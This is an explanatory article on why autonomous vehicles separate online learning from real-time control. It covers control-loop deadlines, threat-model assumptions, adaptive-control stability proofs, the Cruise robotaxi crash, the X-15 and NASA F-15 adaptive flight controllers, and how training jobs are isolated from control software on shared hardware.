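# Separating online learning from real-time control in autonomous vehicles

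## The control loop, the threat model and the ways a vehicle can learn

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or other machine whose sensors and software do some or all of the driving or flying. Road vehicles are usually rated on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). A level 4 car drives itself without a human ready to take over, but only under set conditions, such as within one mapped district of a city. Much of the software comes from machine learning, in which engineers train a model on recorded data. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. In a neural network these are called weights, and there may be many millions of them.

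A developer can stop training before the vehicle goes into service or let the vehicle keep learning in traffic. Continued learning is attractive because streets contain things that were not in the training data. But learning takes computing time and changes the vehicle's behaviour, while braking and steering have to happen on schedule and as tested. This is the reason for separating learning from control.

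### Once round the control loop

The control loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and actuating that a vehicle repeats at a fixed rate. Each cycle begins with the sensors, which run at different rates. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) reports that cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) 10 to 20 sweeps, and radar 10 to 30 readings. Perception software turns each batch of sensor data into detections, such as a cyclist 22 metres ahead and slightly to the left. Tracking links each object's detections over time into a history, which the vehicle uses to estimate the object's speed. Prediction extends each history into the future. Planning picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and control converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, which the actuators carry out.

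The example level 4 car in *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (2021) runs two-dimensional image perception at 30 Hz (30 times a second), and three-dimensional perception, tracking, prediction and planning at 10 Hz each. Commands go to the vehicle at 100 Hz, so each plan lasts 100 milliseconds and is used for about ten consecutive commands. Image perception runs faster than planning because the tracker needs a sequence of images to follow an object, as *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) explains for a similar car.

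Real driving software is a little more complicated than the word "loop" suggests. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) shows the cycle for Autoware, an open-source driving system, as two chains running in parallel. One chain works out where the car is, under a 20 ms deadline. The other works out what is around the car, on a 100 ms timer. Both feed into planning, and control then runs on its own 30 ms timer.

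### Deadlines, and why late can be as bad as wrong

A deadline is the latest time at which a step of the control loop can finish and still be useful. Control must issue its command on time even if perception has not finished, in which case it computes the command from the last information it has. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* calls this "driving blindly".

A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in 100 ms, which is one cycle of a 10 Hz loop. If perception runs three cycles late, the car moves more than four metres in the meantime, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves nearly half a metre, which may be the step from the kerb into the lane. A late but otherwise accurate detection would lead to much the same command as one that arrived on time but placed the pedestrian half a metre back on the pavement.

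The vehicle can also react too slowly even when every step meets its own deadline, because the delays add up along the chain. The total delay from sensor input to actuator output, including the time data spends travelling between programs, is the end-to-end latency. Yano and Azumi describe a subtler fault. When software fuses a lidar sweep with a camera image, the two may have been captured at different instants, and the fused picture then matches neither.

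Large driving models show the difference between the two ways of timing. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted such models to one physical vehicle and gave them 1.2 seconds to deliver each plan. This is much longer than 10 ms because a plan covers a stretch of path, which a faster controller then follows. The median computing time of DriveVA, the highest-scoring candidate, was within the deadline when the vehicle was parked. Its median end-to-end time on the road, over 622 plans in four runs, was 1.50 seconds, in which a car travels about 21 metres at 50 km/h. Some of its rivals would have missed the deadline even with a smaller allowance for transport between programs, although one of them, ReCogDrive, missed by only 4 ms.

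A vehicle can tolerate slow perception if a faster component stays in the control loop. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested this with a driving network whose perception takes about 16 ms per cycle. A small "fast path" adds less than half a millisecond, which keeps the total well within the 50 ms that a 20 Hz loop allows. When perception updates became less frequent, the driving score barely changed as long as the fast path kept issuing commands between them. When the same network instead held its last command until the next perception result, driving collapsed at 5 Hz.

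Execution time also varies, growing with the number of objects in view and the density of the lidar points. The software therefore tends to run slowest in places such as a crowded crossing, where a late answer is most dangerous. Yano and Azumi conclude that designers cannot rule out rare deadline misses on modern processors. Autoware therefore keeps duplicates of some of its functions ready for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an emergency stop in which the car estimates its position from its own motion.

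Learning on the vehicle gives the same computer more tasks whose running times vary. It also requires data, and *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with high-speed driving, warns that logging everything the software produces may itself interfere with real-time execution. A training step needs much more computing than logging does.

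### The threat model

Planning needs some account of what could go wrong. The threat model is the vehicle's internal account of what around it could cause harm and how that could move. (In computer security the same phrase means a list of possible attacks, as when Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, go through a car layer by layer, listing attack surfaces, impacts and mitigations.)

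The threat model holds the objects that the tracker has found, with their positions and speeds, the paths they are likely to take, and bounds on what else they could do. No planner can prepare for everything that is physically possible, because a car that allowed for every pedestrian leaping into the road would never pass one. Human drivers rely on assumptions, and a standard from the engineering body IEEE, number 2846, lists the minimum assumptions that an automated car's safety models should make. According to the overview by IEEE (2022), these cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Each assumption sets a limit on a physical quantity, such as the lateral speed of the car alongside, how hard the car ahead brakes, or how fast a pedestrian turns. The standard also includes scenes in which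 a bus or a building blocks the view, so a threat model may have to contain a cyclist whom no sensor has detected.

Choosing those values is harder. German rules permit the assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which is close to the limit for a car on dry road. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) measured braking instead, using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A script picked out cases of one road user following another. In 328 cases with a car or other larger vehicle in front, the hardest braking was about 2.0 m/s².

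The safe following gap depends heavily on whether the threat model assumes that the car ahead can brake at 2 or 10 m/s², as a textbook calculation shows. A following car at speed *v*, which reacts after a time *r* and then brakes at a rate *b*, stops in the distance *v·r + v²/2b*. The car ahead, at the same speed and braking at its assumed maximum *B*, stops in *v²/2B*. The follower must leave room for the difference. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the follower reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² (United Nations rules for automatic lane keeping treat anything harder as an emergency manoeuvre). If the threat model puts *B* at 10, the safe gap is about 17 metres. If it puts *B* at 2, the follower can brake harder than the leader, and a gap of half a metre counts as safe. With that gap, the follower will hit the leader if the leader brakes at 10 to avoid a child in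 the road.

Three hours of data from one campus can show how hard those cars braked, but not how hard cars ever brake. Certad and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their smallest category, pedestrians walking ahead of a car, which has only three cases. Published pedestrian speeds have the opposite problem, because the highest are too extreme to assume for everyone. IEEE's review lists an average of 1.5 m/s at an unsignalled crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source, and 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker in others. The last figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters on record. A car that assumed it for everyone on the pavement would have to drive very slowly, but assuming 1.5 m/s would leave the car unprepared for anyone who runs.

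No single set of bounds is correct for all streets, because the right bounds depend on the place, the weather and the person. Standards have begun to allow for this, and a recommended practice from IEEE (2024) includes approaches for updating the assumptions as a scene unfolds. Such updating is sensible, but it also means that learning could affect braking. In the calculation above, changing one number changed the safe distance.

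### Four kinds of change

People use "learning" for several things that a vehicle's software does, and they differ in what gets altered, where, and for how long.

**Tracking an object with a fixed model.** The tracker predicts where a cyclist will be in the next frame, compares that with the new detection, and corrects its estimate. If the cyclist brakes from 5 m/s to 3 m/s, its speed estimate follows within a few frames. The contents of the threat model change many times a second, but this is not online learning, because the update rule stays the same for every cyclist and the vehicle can delete an entry with no loss once that cyclist turns off the road.

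**Adjusting a few parameters.** The vehicle changes the model itself, but only one or two of its parameters. The best-known example adjusts confidence in a model of human movement. The model assumes that a pedestrian mostly picks actions with a high reward, such as heading straight for the far kerb, and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). When β is high, the model assigns most of the probability to the actions with the highest reward. As β approaches zero, all actions become equally likely. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a robot estimates this confidence, β, in real time and passes the resulting predictions to a planner with proven safety properties.

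The updating follows Bayes' rule. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes how the robot calculates the probability its model had assigned to each action it observes. In a made-up example, the robot considers a high and a low value of β and starts by giving each a 50% probability. The person then stops suddenly and turns, which the high-β model had given a probability of 2% and the low-β model 20%. The belief in low β rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, and a second equally surprising action raises it to 99%. The robot's predictions of the person's movement spread out, so it keeps a greater distance.

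According to the 2018 paper, the robot adjusts only β because it sees too little of any person to refine a richer model on the spot without overfitting, or mistaking the quirks of a few observations for a pattern. Adjusting only β also has a safety benefit. The designers choose its lowest value in advance, based on how wide a spread of human actions they want to guard against, so an engineer can examine the vehicle's behaviour at both ends of the range before anybody rides in it.

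**Updating network weights on the vehicle.** The vehicle compares what its network predicted with what then happened, computes how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the network uses the same weights in many situations, a change that improves the prediction of delivery robots on one street can worsen the prediction of wheelchairs on another, and there is no short list of settings to check beforehand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and wants different methods of assurance for each. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", weakening their initial safety profile.

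In **fleet retraining**, the vehicles collect data but do no training. The developer trains a new model off the vehicle on data from many vehicles, then releases it as a software update. The model does not change between releases, so the developer has a fixed version to test.

Online learning means changing a learned model on the vehicle, while it is in service, using data gathered in operation. Updating weights on board counts, as does adjusting a parameter such as β, which is the mildest form. Neither tracking nor fleet retraining counts, because tracking leaves the model unchanged and fleet retraining happens off the vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same definition. Its *Concept Paper* on machine learning defines online learning as continuous updating of model parameters from data acquired during operation, and offline learning as a process that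 ends with a frozen model. The paper's guidance applies only to models frozen at the time of approval.

### Two cases that strain the definition

Estimating tyre grip is hard to separate cleanly from online learning. Many cars could use a filter that measures how much the wheels slip under a given braking force and estimates the friction coefficient μ between tyre and road. Like β, μ is a parameter estimated from data gathered in operation, and it changes on the vehicle in service. But the friction formula comes from physics rather than training, so there is no learned model to change. The filter estimates a property of the road, much as a tracker estimates the speed of a cyclist, so it falls outside online learning. It would count as online learning if an engineer replaced the formula with a neural network and let the filter adjust the network's weights.

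That ruling only settles terminology, and a wrong estimate can be dangerous either way. The shortest stopping distance is about *v²/2μg*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, a μ of 0.8 gives 12 metres and a μ of 0.3, plausible for packed snow, gives 33. If the filter still estimates 0.8 on the snow, the calculated stopping distance is 21 metres too short, even though no learning took place. *Beyond Planning* includes a similar case, in which an observer estimates a steering bias that the experimenters had injected, and the controller can then compensate for it. Quantities like these need limits and checks for the same reason that β does.

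The other hard case is a network that adapts even though its weights are frozen. *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) formally proves that a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, can recognise signals with an unknown parameter by adjusting that state while every weight stays fixed. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024) gives a small example in which a network of 20 units follows a periodic path. Errors flow back into the system as an input, and further networks compute the effect a weight change would have had and apply it without changing any weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews a family of networks in which a trained part continually rewrites a matrix of "fast weights" as inputs arrive, and connects this family to the transformer, the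 design behind today's language models.

None of this work concerns cars. An existence proof and a 20-unit demonstration show that a network with frozen weights can adapt its behaviour, but not how much any particular driving network does. Still, a developer can no longer argue that a network's behaviour has stayed the same since the test just because its weights have.

By the definition above, such a network is not learning online. Its memory makes it somewhat like the tracker, whose estimates also change under a fixed rule. But a tracker's memory holds positions and speeds, which an engineer can read and compare with the street, while a large network's memory holds numbers with no agreed meaning. Resetting the network and replaying its behaviour are still easier than with changing weights. Clearing the memory returns the network to its tested starting point, and replaying the same inputs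 from there should reproduce the same behaviour, apart from small numerical differences. Testing is still harder than for a network without memory, because testers must check its response to whole histories of driving, and there are vastly more of these than single scenes.

### The separated arrangement

Engineers who want the benefits of learning without its hazards mostly use a layout in which a separate part with fixed rules stands between the learning part and the actuators. The learning part may propose an action, as a learned controller does when it outputs a steering angle or a path. It may also supply information, as the confidence estimate does when it widens the range of a pedestrian's predicted movements. The fixed part, whose rules do not change while the vehicle is in service, checks both against limits that the designers set in advance and determines what reaches the brakes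 and the steering. IEEE's overview describes a simple version, in which a monitor next to the trajectory planner checks each planned path against the assumptions about other road users. The fixed part has to meet its deadline in every round, so when the learner is late, the fixed part continues with the last values it accepted or with more cautious ones.

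## Should learning happen inside the control loop?

In the separated design, the learner can only make proposals to a fixed part of the system, so it cannot correct that part even when the learner's model of the road is better. Engineers accept this limitation for four reasons: a model that changes after approval can behave in ways nobody tested, training steps take variable time and computing power, the vehicle's own behaviour shapes the data it learns from, and a small fixed part can keep the vehicle safe whatever the learner does.

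### The argument for separation

Approval covers one set of parameters. If a developer tests a network over a million kilometres and the car then makes ten thousand small updates to it in the first month, the test record describes a network that the car no longer runs. Small updates can also have large effects. If a planner brakes when the estimated probability of someone stepping out exceeds 50%, an update that lowers the estimate from 51% to 49% will make the car drive on instead of braking. Two cars that leave the factory identical will differ after a week of learning on different streets, so an engineer who investigates a crash first has to recover the model that the car was running at the time.

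Training also takes more computing time and memory than prediction. Prediction runs the network forward once, while updating the weights also requires storing every layer's intermediate results and working backward through them. The time this takes depends on how many examples the car has just encountered, but the control loop needs a limit that holds in the worst case.

A car that learns as it drives can bias its own data. Suppose it approaches a crossing assertively, holding its speed until late. Most pedestrians notice and wait at the kerb. The car records that pedestrians wait, its threat model raises the probability that the next one will, and the planner slows even later.

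Suppose 95 in 100 pedestrians wait for a car that holds its speed, and 40 in 100 wait for a car that slows. The planner holds speed when the model's estimate of the chance that a pedestrian will wait is above 80%, and slows otherwise. A car that starts with an estimate of 90% holds its speed, and its estimate rises towards 95%. An identical one that starts at 70% slows down, and its estimate falls towards 40%. After a month on the same street with the same pedestrians, one car's model predicts that most of them will wait, and the other's predicts that most won't.

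Each model correctly predicts what happens around its own car, so an engineer who compared predictions with outcomes, the usual way to catch a bad model, would pass both. Yet the assertive car is going faster than before when it meets the five people in 100 who do not wait, perhaps because they are looking the other way. Making the model account for the car's own speed would separate the 95 from the 40, but the assertive car would still have hardly any examples of slowing down to learn from.

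A fixed rule can check the learner's plan against the stopping distance. The rule works the same way however the learner arrived at the plan, and it is small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

### Why freezing the model is not safe either

Streets keep changing after a model is frozen. Electric scooters appear, a city redraws a junction, and ice forms within an hour. A frozen model will then also behave in ways nobody tested, which is the best reply to the worry about untested behaviour in models that keep learning. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument forcefully in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*. A network with fixed parameters has to interpret every new situation through what it learned before deployment, and they argue that more training data cannot remove the mismatch between new situations and that earlier training.

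In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes the loss of a B-1A bomber in 1984, after its wings changed their sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel. The control system could not handle the resulting change in stability, and the aircraft went out of control. A controller that adjusted itself might have handled the change.

Some controllers that learn inside the control loop come with proofs. In adaptive control, the controller changes its own parameters in response to the difference between the vehicle's behavior and a reference model's. A textbook case shows how such a proof begins. The vehicle obeys *ẋ = a·x + u*, where *x* is the quantity to control, the dot means rate of change, *u* is the command, and *a* is an unknown number. The engineer wants *x* to follow a reference *ẋₘ = −xₘ + r*, where *r* is the driver's or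 pilot's input, and sets *u = −θ·x + r*, where *θ* is the parameter the controller adjusts. The ideal value of *θ* is *a + 1*. If the tracking error is *e = x − xₘ* and the parameter error is *d = θ − (a + 1)*, then *ė = −e − d·x*.

The energy *V = ½e² + d²/(2λ)*, called a Lyapunov function, combines the tracking error *e* and the parameter error *d*, where *λ* is a learning rate. If the controller updates the parameter by *θ̇ = λ·e·x*, the terms containing *d* cancel, which leaves *V̇ = −e²*. *V* can therefore never grow, so neither error can exceed a bound set by their starting values.

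This guarantee applies to a controller that learns inside the loop, and a proof of this general type covered the neural networks that NASA later flew on an F-15. But the guarantee depends on its assumptions, which in the example are that *a* stays constant and that the actuator delivers *u* exactly and immediately. The method also scales badly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition behind the standard update law often fails in complex systems, and that strict proofs normally cover only a limited number of variables.

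### The Online Active Learning proposal

Shen and colleagues want to combine a deep network's capacity with adaptive control's constant correction. In their design, the network predicts what the sensors will measure. The error *e* is the measurement minus the prediction, and the weights change by *Δθ = λ·Jᵀ·e*, where *J* describes how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. Nobody has to label the data, because the sensor measurements serve as the training targets.

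A network that has to reproduce its own input could copy it, which would give zero error without any learning. The design prevents this by making the network reconstruct one sensor's data from another's, or the present reading from an earlier one and the motion in between. Other versions compute an error at each layer, because an error passed back through many layers can shrink to nothing or grow uncontrollably.

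The stability argument again uses an energy, *L = ½eᵀe*. One part of its rate of change comes from changes in the measurements that the network fails to track. The other comes from learning and equals *−λ‖Jᵀe‖²*, which is never positive. Shen and colleagues treat the first part as negligible compared with the second, in which case the energy cannot rise.

That assumption is weakest where a car most needs help. In a simple case with one measurement and one weight, each learning step leaves a fraction *1 − λJ²* of the old error and adds the change *c* that the network did not foresee, so the error settles at *c/(λJ²)* instead of zero. If *λJ²* is 0.1, the error settles at ten times the unforeseen change per step. A higher learning rate *λ* reduces it, but once *λJ²* exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the error grows.

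The energy *L* also omits the parameter error, which *V* included in the textbook proof, and contains only the prediction error. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that good output tracking does not by itself keep all the parameters well behaved. They add damping to the weights, but leave the full stability proof to a companion paper and validation on particular tasks to later studies. The paper therefore offers an architecture and a plausible direction for a proof, but no driving results yet. Its update law also would not help at the crossing, because both cars predict their own surroundings well and have little error left to correct.

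Shen and colleagues note that a large prediction error can signal that the vehicle has left familiar conditions. This part of the proposal doesn't require learning in the control loop, because a car could slow down in response to the signal while its model's weights stay fixed.

### Would learning have prevented the Cruise crash?

Shen and colleagues cite repeated collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and the October 2023 crash in San Francisco of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, to show how departures from the training data lead to unsafe behaviour. Their source for the crash is a US regulator's press release about Cruise's failure to report it fully, which is poor evidence for a claim about training data.

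Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the root cause. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from their published findings, describes a 109-page legal report, much of it about who knew what and who told whom, and a redacted 86-page technical report. Neither firm was disinterested. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Exponent was also working for Cruise.

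A vehicle one car length ahead of a Cruise robotaxi, in the adjacent lane, struck a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with injuries.

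Learning on the road would not have prevented the first impact. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted it, as Fox Business also reports, and the car slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian. No update law can learn a new kind of event from one example in that time.

The dragging is a better test because it was avoidable. A large prediction error might have shown that something was wrong, but the right response was to stop, which requires no change of weights. A learner that kept reducing its prediction error while the car moved would, if anything, have begun to treat the drag as normal. The car seems to have registered an impact, since it assigned one to the wrong part of its body. A fixed rule to stop after any impact, and stay stopped until a person had checked, would have needed only that information.

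Fleet retraining could have helped afterwards by adding the crash to the data for the next release. The same is true of the collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Those collisions are stronger evidence than the Cruise crash that frozen models miss things, but a car learning on its own could learn from such a collision only after having one.

### The X-15

The oldest flight evidence comes from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. The MH-96 adjusted its gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error in the aircraft's rotation. This was not online learning in the strict sense, because the MH-96 contained no trained model.

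*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a controller that raised each gain until its output began to oscillate at frequencies where instability was likely, and then lowered it. This kept the gains as high as possible in both thin and thick air, and pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as good as the two X–15s with fixed gains. The method also kept the controller constantly close to instability.

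Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Instrument warnings came on, the nose drifted to the right, and near the top of the climb Adams switched to manual control without disengaging the MH-96. He reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

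Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. They also fault the ground controllers, who kept telling Adams that he looked good, and judge that he could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

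The accident was not simply a case of untested behaviour, because engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain. NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* also lists actuator rate limits among the problems met during development. The aircraft had no safeguard to take the MH-96 out of the loop when it misbehaved, so that step depended on a pilot who had just come out of a spin.

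Dydek and colleagues think that modern theory would have saved the aircraft. They approximated the electrical arcing as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their simulated MH-96 failed much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller, which has a stability proof and accounts for limits on actuator travel, recovered and completed the manoeuvre. But the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and their claim that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with today's controllers goes well beyond what one simulated failure can show.

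### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later tested neural networks that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The network added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. It had only seven weights for pitch, and the software updated them 80 times a second in proportion to the remaining error. NASA added dead zones, so that small errors caused no learning, and limited the size of each weight.

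The network also had limited authority over the aircraft. It ran on a separate single-channel processor, while the conventional control laws and the safety limits ran on computers with four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the main safeguard, a floating limiter, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The limiter kept the network's command inside a slowly moving window, within which the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there and signaled the network to stop learning. If this lasted a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the aircraft went back to its conventional controller.

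Larson and colleagues tested the limiter in simulation by making the network's command jump to its extreme. An earlier monitor, which only checked whether the aircraft had left its permitted envelope, disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. With the floating limiter, the peak was about 2.3 g. In a few simulated cases, however, the limiter switched the network off within moments of engagement. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

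The networks helped when the aircraft became less stable. Engineers simulated damage by changing how the canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. At one of the more severe settings, the control loop would have become unstable if its gain had fallen by about 18% without learning, or about 44% with it. Learning also raised the phase margin, which measures how much extra delay the loop tolerates, from 17 to 46 degrees. Bosworth calculated these margins with the network weights fixed at their average over the test manoeuvre, so the margins don't account for the weights changing during it.

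The weights also kept changing when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, and one of them reached its limit. The extra learning raised the loop gain, which improved tracking but reduced the margin against instability at high frequencies. Bosworth notes that the learning rule had no measure of the stability margin and would react only once oscillations began. The MH-96 had the same weakness, but the F-15 had hard limits on its weights.

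A second test froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports no consistent improvement from learning. Pitch control generally improved, but one pilot encountered a rolling oscillation in two of the three failure cases and rated sideways control at 7 in both, compared with 4 and 3 without learning. The dead zones, which were meant to prevent too much learning, were part of the cause. The roll errors during the oscillation were too small to trigger learning, so the network did not correct the problem.

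A real version of the crossing example occurred in the same test. The pilots were also adapting, and had unconsciously begun to push the stick diagonally to make up for the frozen surface. This made pitch and roll rise and fall together in the data, which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think could have affected how the weights changed.

### Which changes need separating

Tracking with a fixed model raises none of the three concerns about learning, because the model stays as the developer tested it and each update takes little computation.

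Fleet retraining avoids the concerns about timing and untested changes. The data is still just as distorted, and the distortion may do more harm, because a fleet of assertive cars will record many pedestrians waiting and one release will spread the mistaken lesson to every car. The developer at least has time to look for the distortion, for instance by having some cars slow early on purpose and comparing how pedestrians respond.

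When a controller adapts only a few parameters, timing is a minor concern, because the update can be a short, fixed calculation, as it was on the F-15. The feedback concern is real, but designers' limits cap how far an estimate such as β can drift. Untested behaviour is harder to deal with. Engineers can examine both ends of a parameter's range, sometimes with a proof as well, but the MH-96 adjusted little more than one gain per axis and still caused oscillations that broke up an aircraft. Tests therefore have to cover how a parameter changes over time and what happens when the actuators reach their limits, as well as the parameter's extreme values.

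All three worries apply fully to updating the weights of a large network on the vehicle. Seven weights did not reliably settle on the F-15, and a driving network may have millions. The case for separation is strong here, provided that the fixed part can do its job. The F-15 flights only partly support that condition. The floating limiter guarded against violent commands, which it could recognise from the command alone, but it did not prevent the rolling oscillation. To keep a car from hitting a pedestrian, the fixed part must also detect the pedestrian, and it may fail to do so at the same moment as the learner.

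## Isolating learning software on the vehicle's computer

NASA's F-15 kept its learning network on a separate processor. Makers of cars and robots are instead putting more programs on fewer chips, because every extra computer adds cost, weight and wiring. A training job can therefore run on the same chip as the program that controls the brakes, and engineers have to prevent the training job from delaying that program or corrupting its data.

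### Freedom from interference

Isolation means arranging software and hardware so that a fault or delay in one part cannot disturb another. The car industry calls this freedom from interference, a term from ISO 26262, its safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's definition, which is roughly that one part's failure must not cause another to fail in a way that could break a safety requirement.

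ISO 26262 gives safety requirements a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how easily a driver could prevent them. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a highly automated car generally gets the worst rating for driver control, so its requirements tend to be near the top level. Programs that share a computer must all meet the highest level that any of them needs, unless the developer can show freedom from interference. A training job could hardly meet level D, because it runs on large open-source libraries that were not written to the standard. In practice, it can share a computer with the braking software only if the developer isolates it.

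AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that standardises much of the software in cars, describes faults that it wants developers to consider. Some involve memory, such as when one program overwrites another's data or changes a value that another program is still reading. A hardware unit can prevent the overwriting by blocking a program from accessing memory outside its own region.

Other faults involve timing. AUTOSAR's operating system limits how long each task may run (its execution budget) and how long it may hold a shared resource. It enforces budgets instead of deadlines because the task that misses a deadline often didn't cause the delay. For example, if a training job occupies the processor for 8 ms too long, the control task finishes late. A separate component, the watchdog, checks that programs report in when they should. One of its checks measures the time between two points in a program,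 but it never triggers if the program hangs before the second point. Developers therefore need another check that expects a regular signal that the program is still running.

Isolation also covers the exchange of data. A message should arrive intact, once, in the right order and from the right sender, so the sender adds control data, such as a checksum, which the receiver verifies. AUTOSAR acknowledges that its version of this protection includes no time stamps and so cannot guarantee that the data is current.

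These mechanisms are well established on AUTOSAR's Classic platform, which suits small controllers. Learning software needs much more powerful computers, and *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) describes significant difficulties in achieving the same isolation on the newer Adaptive platform.

### Worst-case execution time and its neighbours

The worst-case execution time of a task is the longest it can take to run on a given computer, over every permitted input and possible hardware state. It can be longer than any time engineers have measured. To show that a control task always meets its deadline, engineers need to know this time and the longest that other work can delay the task.

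Learning and control software are hard to separate on a chip with several processor cores. The cores share caches (small, fast memories), the bus and the memory controller, so a program's running time depends on what the other cores are doing. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) estimates the worst-case running time of small programs, such as a binary search, separately for each program that might run beside them. Aviation guidance asks developers to demonstrate the "maximum credible interference" from shared hardware. According to *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026), developers often rely on measurements or generous safety margins. The paper offers a formal bound, but only for hardware independently shown to satisfy its assumptions.

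Other programs can slow a control task even when it has its own core. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an attack on a task that had its own core and its own share of the cache. The cache is divided into banks, each of which can serve a limited number of requests at a time. The attacker flooded one bank, so the victim's requests to that bank had to queue, which slowed the victim by up to ten times. The slowdown disappeared when the two programs used different banks. With a tenfold slowdown, a control step that takes 4 ms alone would take 40 ms, which is longer than the 30 ms period of Autoware's control timer. An ordinary training job should do less harm because it doesn't target one bank, but it moves large amounts of data through memory for as long as it runs.

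Neural networks usually run on an accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU), where sharing is even harder. In *Fulcrum*, Prashanthi S. K., Taluri and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, while the same kind of network processed incoming images. They allowed between 600 and 1,200 ms for each result. When the GPU's own scheduler switched between the two jobs, often more than a quarter of the results were late, and in some configurations more than half were. Giving the image processing higher priority did not fix this, because the priority takes effect only when a running block of work finishes.

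Their own scheduler, which ran one job at a time and fitted whole training batches into the gaps, kept every result within its time limit, although training sometimes slowed down. But those limits are six to twelve times as long as a 100 ms perception cycle. If perception needs the GPU for 70 ms of each cycle, a training batch has to fit into the remaining 30 ms, so a 50 ms batch can never run.

Researchers are trying to make the training job smaller or to build hardware for it. *Legilimens* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for retraining by a factor of 2.8 to 10 on the kind of chip used in drones and dashcams. *DaCapo* (2024) proposes a chip design that runs the network, labels new data and retrains at the same time, and reports using 254 times less power than a GPU-based system. Both are designed for video analysis, where a late result is less serious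 than it is in steering.

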